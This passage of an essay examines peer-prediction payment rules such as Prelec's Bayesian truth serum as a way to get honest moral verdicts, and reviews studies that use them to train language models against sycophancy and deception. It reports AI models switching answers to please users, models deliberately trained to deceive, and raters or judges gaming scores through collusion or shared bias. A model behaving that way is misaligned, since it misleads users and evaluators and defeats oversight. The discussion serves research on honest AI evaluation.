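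Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the evaluator to know the prior. It asks each person for her own answer and her prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the scores as follows. Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who gave answer k, let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and let yₖ be this person's prediction. Someone who gives answer k receives

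information score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

and everyone also receives

prediction score = Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If 30% of people blame the woman and everyone predicted 20%, those who blamed her earn log(0.3 / 0.2) ≈ 0.41, and those who blamed the flatmate earn log(0.7 / 0.8) ≈ −0.13.

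This rewards honesty because people who share a prior treat their own signals as evidence about other people's. In the earlier example, a rater who found an action impermissible expects 38% of the others to agree with her, while one who found it permissible expects only 22% to call it impermissible. The average prediction falls between the two, so the dissenting rater expects her answer to be more common than predicted. With many raters, she expects an information score of 0.13 for answering honestly and −0.31 for conforming.

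The result requires many people who share a prior, signals that are independent given the true distribution of opinions, and a different belief about that distribution for each signal. The table compares the dissenting rater's expected payments under each rule if everyone else is honest. The rules use different scales, so payments are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | What the evaluator needs | Payment for honesty | Payment for conforming |
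|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Two raters | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Agreement beyond chance | Several similar cases | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Original peer prediction | The prior and the raters' accuracy | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Peer truth serum | How often each answer usually occurs | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian truth serum | Answers and predictions from many raters | 0.13 | −0.31 |

### Trials with language models

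Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score free-form answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one AI's answer is, with and without seeing another AI's answer to the same question:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source gets a higher score if its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and the correct answers were not used in training.

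The study used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, including law and philosophy, but every question had an answer that a program could check. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy in a subject was 0.66 for science and mathematics, 0.33 for other subjects and 0.02 for the humanities. Since the scores barely tracked accuracy on humanities questions that have agreed answers, it would be risky to trust the method on disputes that have none.

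Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models judge whether a fourth model's answers were correct. They counted how often each pair of judges gave each combination of verdicts and rewarded the judges according to the determinant of that table. For the two honest raters in the example, the determinant is 0.58 × 0.10 − 0.16² ≈ 0.032, half the corrected agreement score. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets a determinant of zero.

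Over ten rounds, each judge adjusted its verdicts to earn more, and the group then voted. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 71%, compared with 60% for the best alternative. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues say the method is limited to factual questions.

Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy directly. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters a true-or-false question, added a user's opinion and drew 64 answers, each with a prediction of how people would answer. They treated the 64 answers as Prelec's respondents and trained the model to favour those with the highest truth serum scores. After training, the share of test questions on which the model changed its answer when the user's opinion was present fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy with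 the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%.

They also tried other rewards on the same model:

| Reward used in training | Change in answers that switched (percentage points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| A version of the truth serum for small groups | +11 | −13 |
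| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

The full truth serum did about as well as training on correct answers. But the prediction score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why it worked nearly as well alone. So the theory may not explain the improvement. They ran each version once, on a test set of 100 questions. Three of the four other models they trained showed no significant reduction in switching on these questions. Training on synthetic examples with correct answers cut switching slightly more, using about one eightieth of the compute.

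Their test closest to a moral question used five-turn conversations built around a stereotype, in which answering "false" always meant rejecting the stereotype. A model that always answered "false" would have scored perfectly. None of the three projects tested a real moral dispute in which the verdict was open.

### When raters settle on an empty answer

Honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, but it isn't the only one. Under the original method, two raters who always say "permissible" score −0.24 each, while two honest raters average −0.56. Raters score higher when both conform, and neither gains by stopping alone.

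People may find such arrangements. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game and could see what each outcome would pay. These workers reported less truthfully than workers whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Honesty took no effort in that game, so the payments had little to improve, and the workers could easily see which answers paid best. An AI in training also gets many chances to discover which answers are rewarded.

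Later rules deal with part of this problem. Some reward only agreement beyond chance, so two raters who always say "permissible" earn nothing, because they match just as often on unrelated cases. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, adjusted the original payments so that honest answers earn more than the alternatives, though the evaluator must still know the prior. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group can't raise its information score above the honest level by agreeing on a common rule for answering.

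Two raters who both report the opposite of what they see would still earn as much as honest ones. This seems unlikely to happen by accident, and a few cases with known answers would reveal it. A model that has already stopped disagreeing is a more practical problem. If all 64 answers side with the user and predict that everyone will, each one scores zero, so training wouldn't reinforce any of them over the others. A model that always sides with the woman would therefore keep doing so.

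### Raters who share a bias

Peer prediction assumes that any agreement between two raters beyond chance comes from the case itself. If they share a bias that varies from case to case, the score rewards the bias.

Suppose the raters read accounts of quarrels between two flatmates, A and B, each of whom tells half the stories. If both raters always blame whoever isn't telling the story, their verdicts match every time on the same case and half the time on unrelated cases, so each scores 0.5 (1 − 0.5). Two careful raters who are right 80% of the time would each score 0.18 (0.68 − 0.5) if A and B were equally often at fault. A careful rater paired with a biased one would score zero, because who tells the story is unrelated to who was at fault. She would score higher if she adopted the same bias.

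The score also depends on how the evaluator records the verdicts. If raters report whether the narrator was at fault, instead of naming A or B, always siding with the narrator becomes a constant answer and earns 0. But if half the narrators sound upset and raters side only with those, they earn 0.5 again. A neutral account would remove that cue, and a mixed panel could help if its members don't all respond to it.

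Shared mistakes are a practical danger for AI raters. Chen and colleagues assume that their judges' signals are independent given the truth because the models run separately, but such models can still share errors, as an AI judge and its grader can. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four AIs with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The scores favoured honest answers when one of the four was deceptive, and deceptive answers when at least half were. A much smaller expert was harder to mislead, perhaps because it knew too little to predict an answer without relying on the source.

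Evidence on simple voting is mixed. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same work, reports that the models often made the same mistakes.

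By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models was the best way to choose among 12 candidate answers on nearly every benchmark it tried. On one set of competition mathematics problems, choosing by agreement did as well as a selector that knew the answers. The paper attributes this to models making different errors, but it also finds some shared errors that consensus can't remove. Independent mistakes rarely coincide in mathematics because there are countless possible wrong answers, whereas two raters who both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer.

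### Raters who start from different beliefs

Under the original method, the evaluator's calculations assume that raters hold a particular prior, which is 90% in the example. A rater who privately thinks that more than about 95% of such actions are permissible would score better by hiding a contrary signal, because she expects too few other raters to have seen the same signal. Rewarding agreement beyond chance avoids this problem, because her signal still makes her think the other rater is more likely to dissent on this case than on others.

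With the truth serum, the evaluator doesn't need to know the prior, but the raters still have to share it. Suppose a vegetarian believes that eating meat is wrong. She knows that only 5% of raters will agree with her, and she expects the others to predict 10%. Her honest answer would score log(0.05 / 0.10) ≈ −0.69, while calling it permissible would score log(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.05. The truth serum rewards dissent from someone who takes her own view as a sign that others share it, but she knows that few do. Many moral disagreements may be like this.

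Qiu and colleagues offer a partial reply by proving that honesty is still approximately the best strategy when priors differ, if the AIs giving answers and the experts scoring them are numerous and come from the same varied population. A lie that would suit one expert's beliefs then gains little from the others. The more the priors differ, the larger both groups must be. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their method may have resisted deception better in science and mathematics because priors differ less there, though they didn't test this.

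### Honest reports and right answers

Even with a perfect payment rule, an evaluator would learn only what each rater's own reading supported. If the readings are bad, honest reports of them will be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their results "say nothing about correctness" and that their reward would preserve the errors of a model with mistaken beliefs. The accuracy gains came from a model that could often produce the right answer but abandoned it under pressure.

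How much this matters depends on what makes a moral verdict right. Prelec designed the truth serum for subjective questions. If raters' actual attitudes settle a moral question, an evaluator needs honest reports of those attitudes. If the right verdict is the one raters would reach after ideal reflection, they should hear both flatmates before they report. For a moral realist, honest reports are evidence whose value depends on how well the raters judge.

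If the southern editors who privately opposed lynching had each expected the others to defend it, a confidential survey scored by the Bayesian truth serum would have given them a reason to say what they thought. But it would not have drawn opposition from readers who sincerely approved of lynching.
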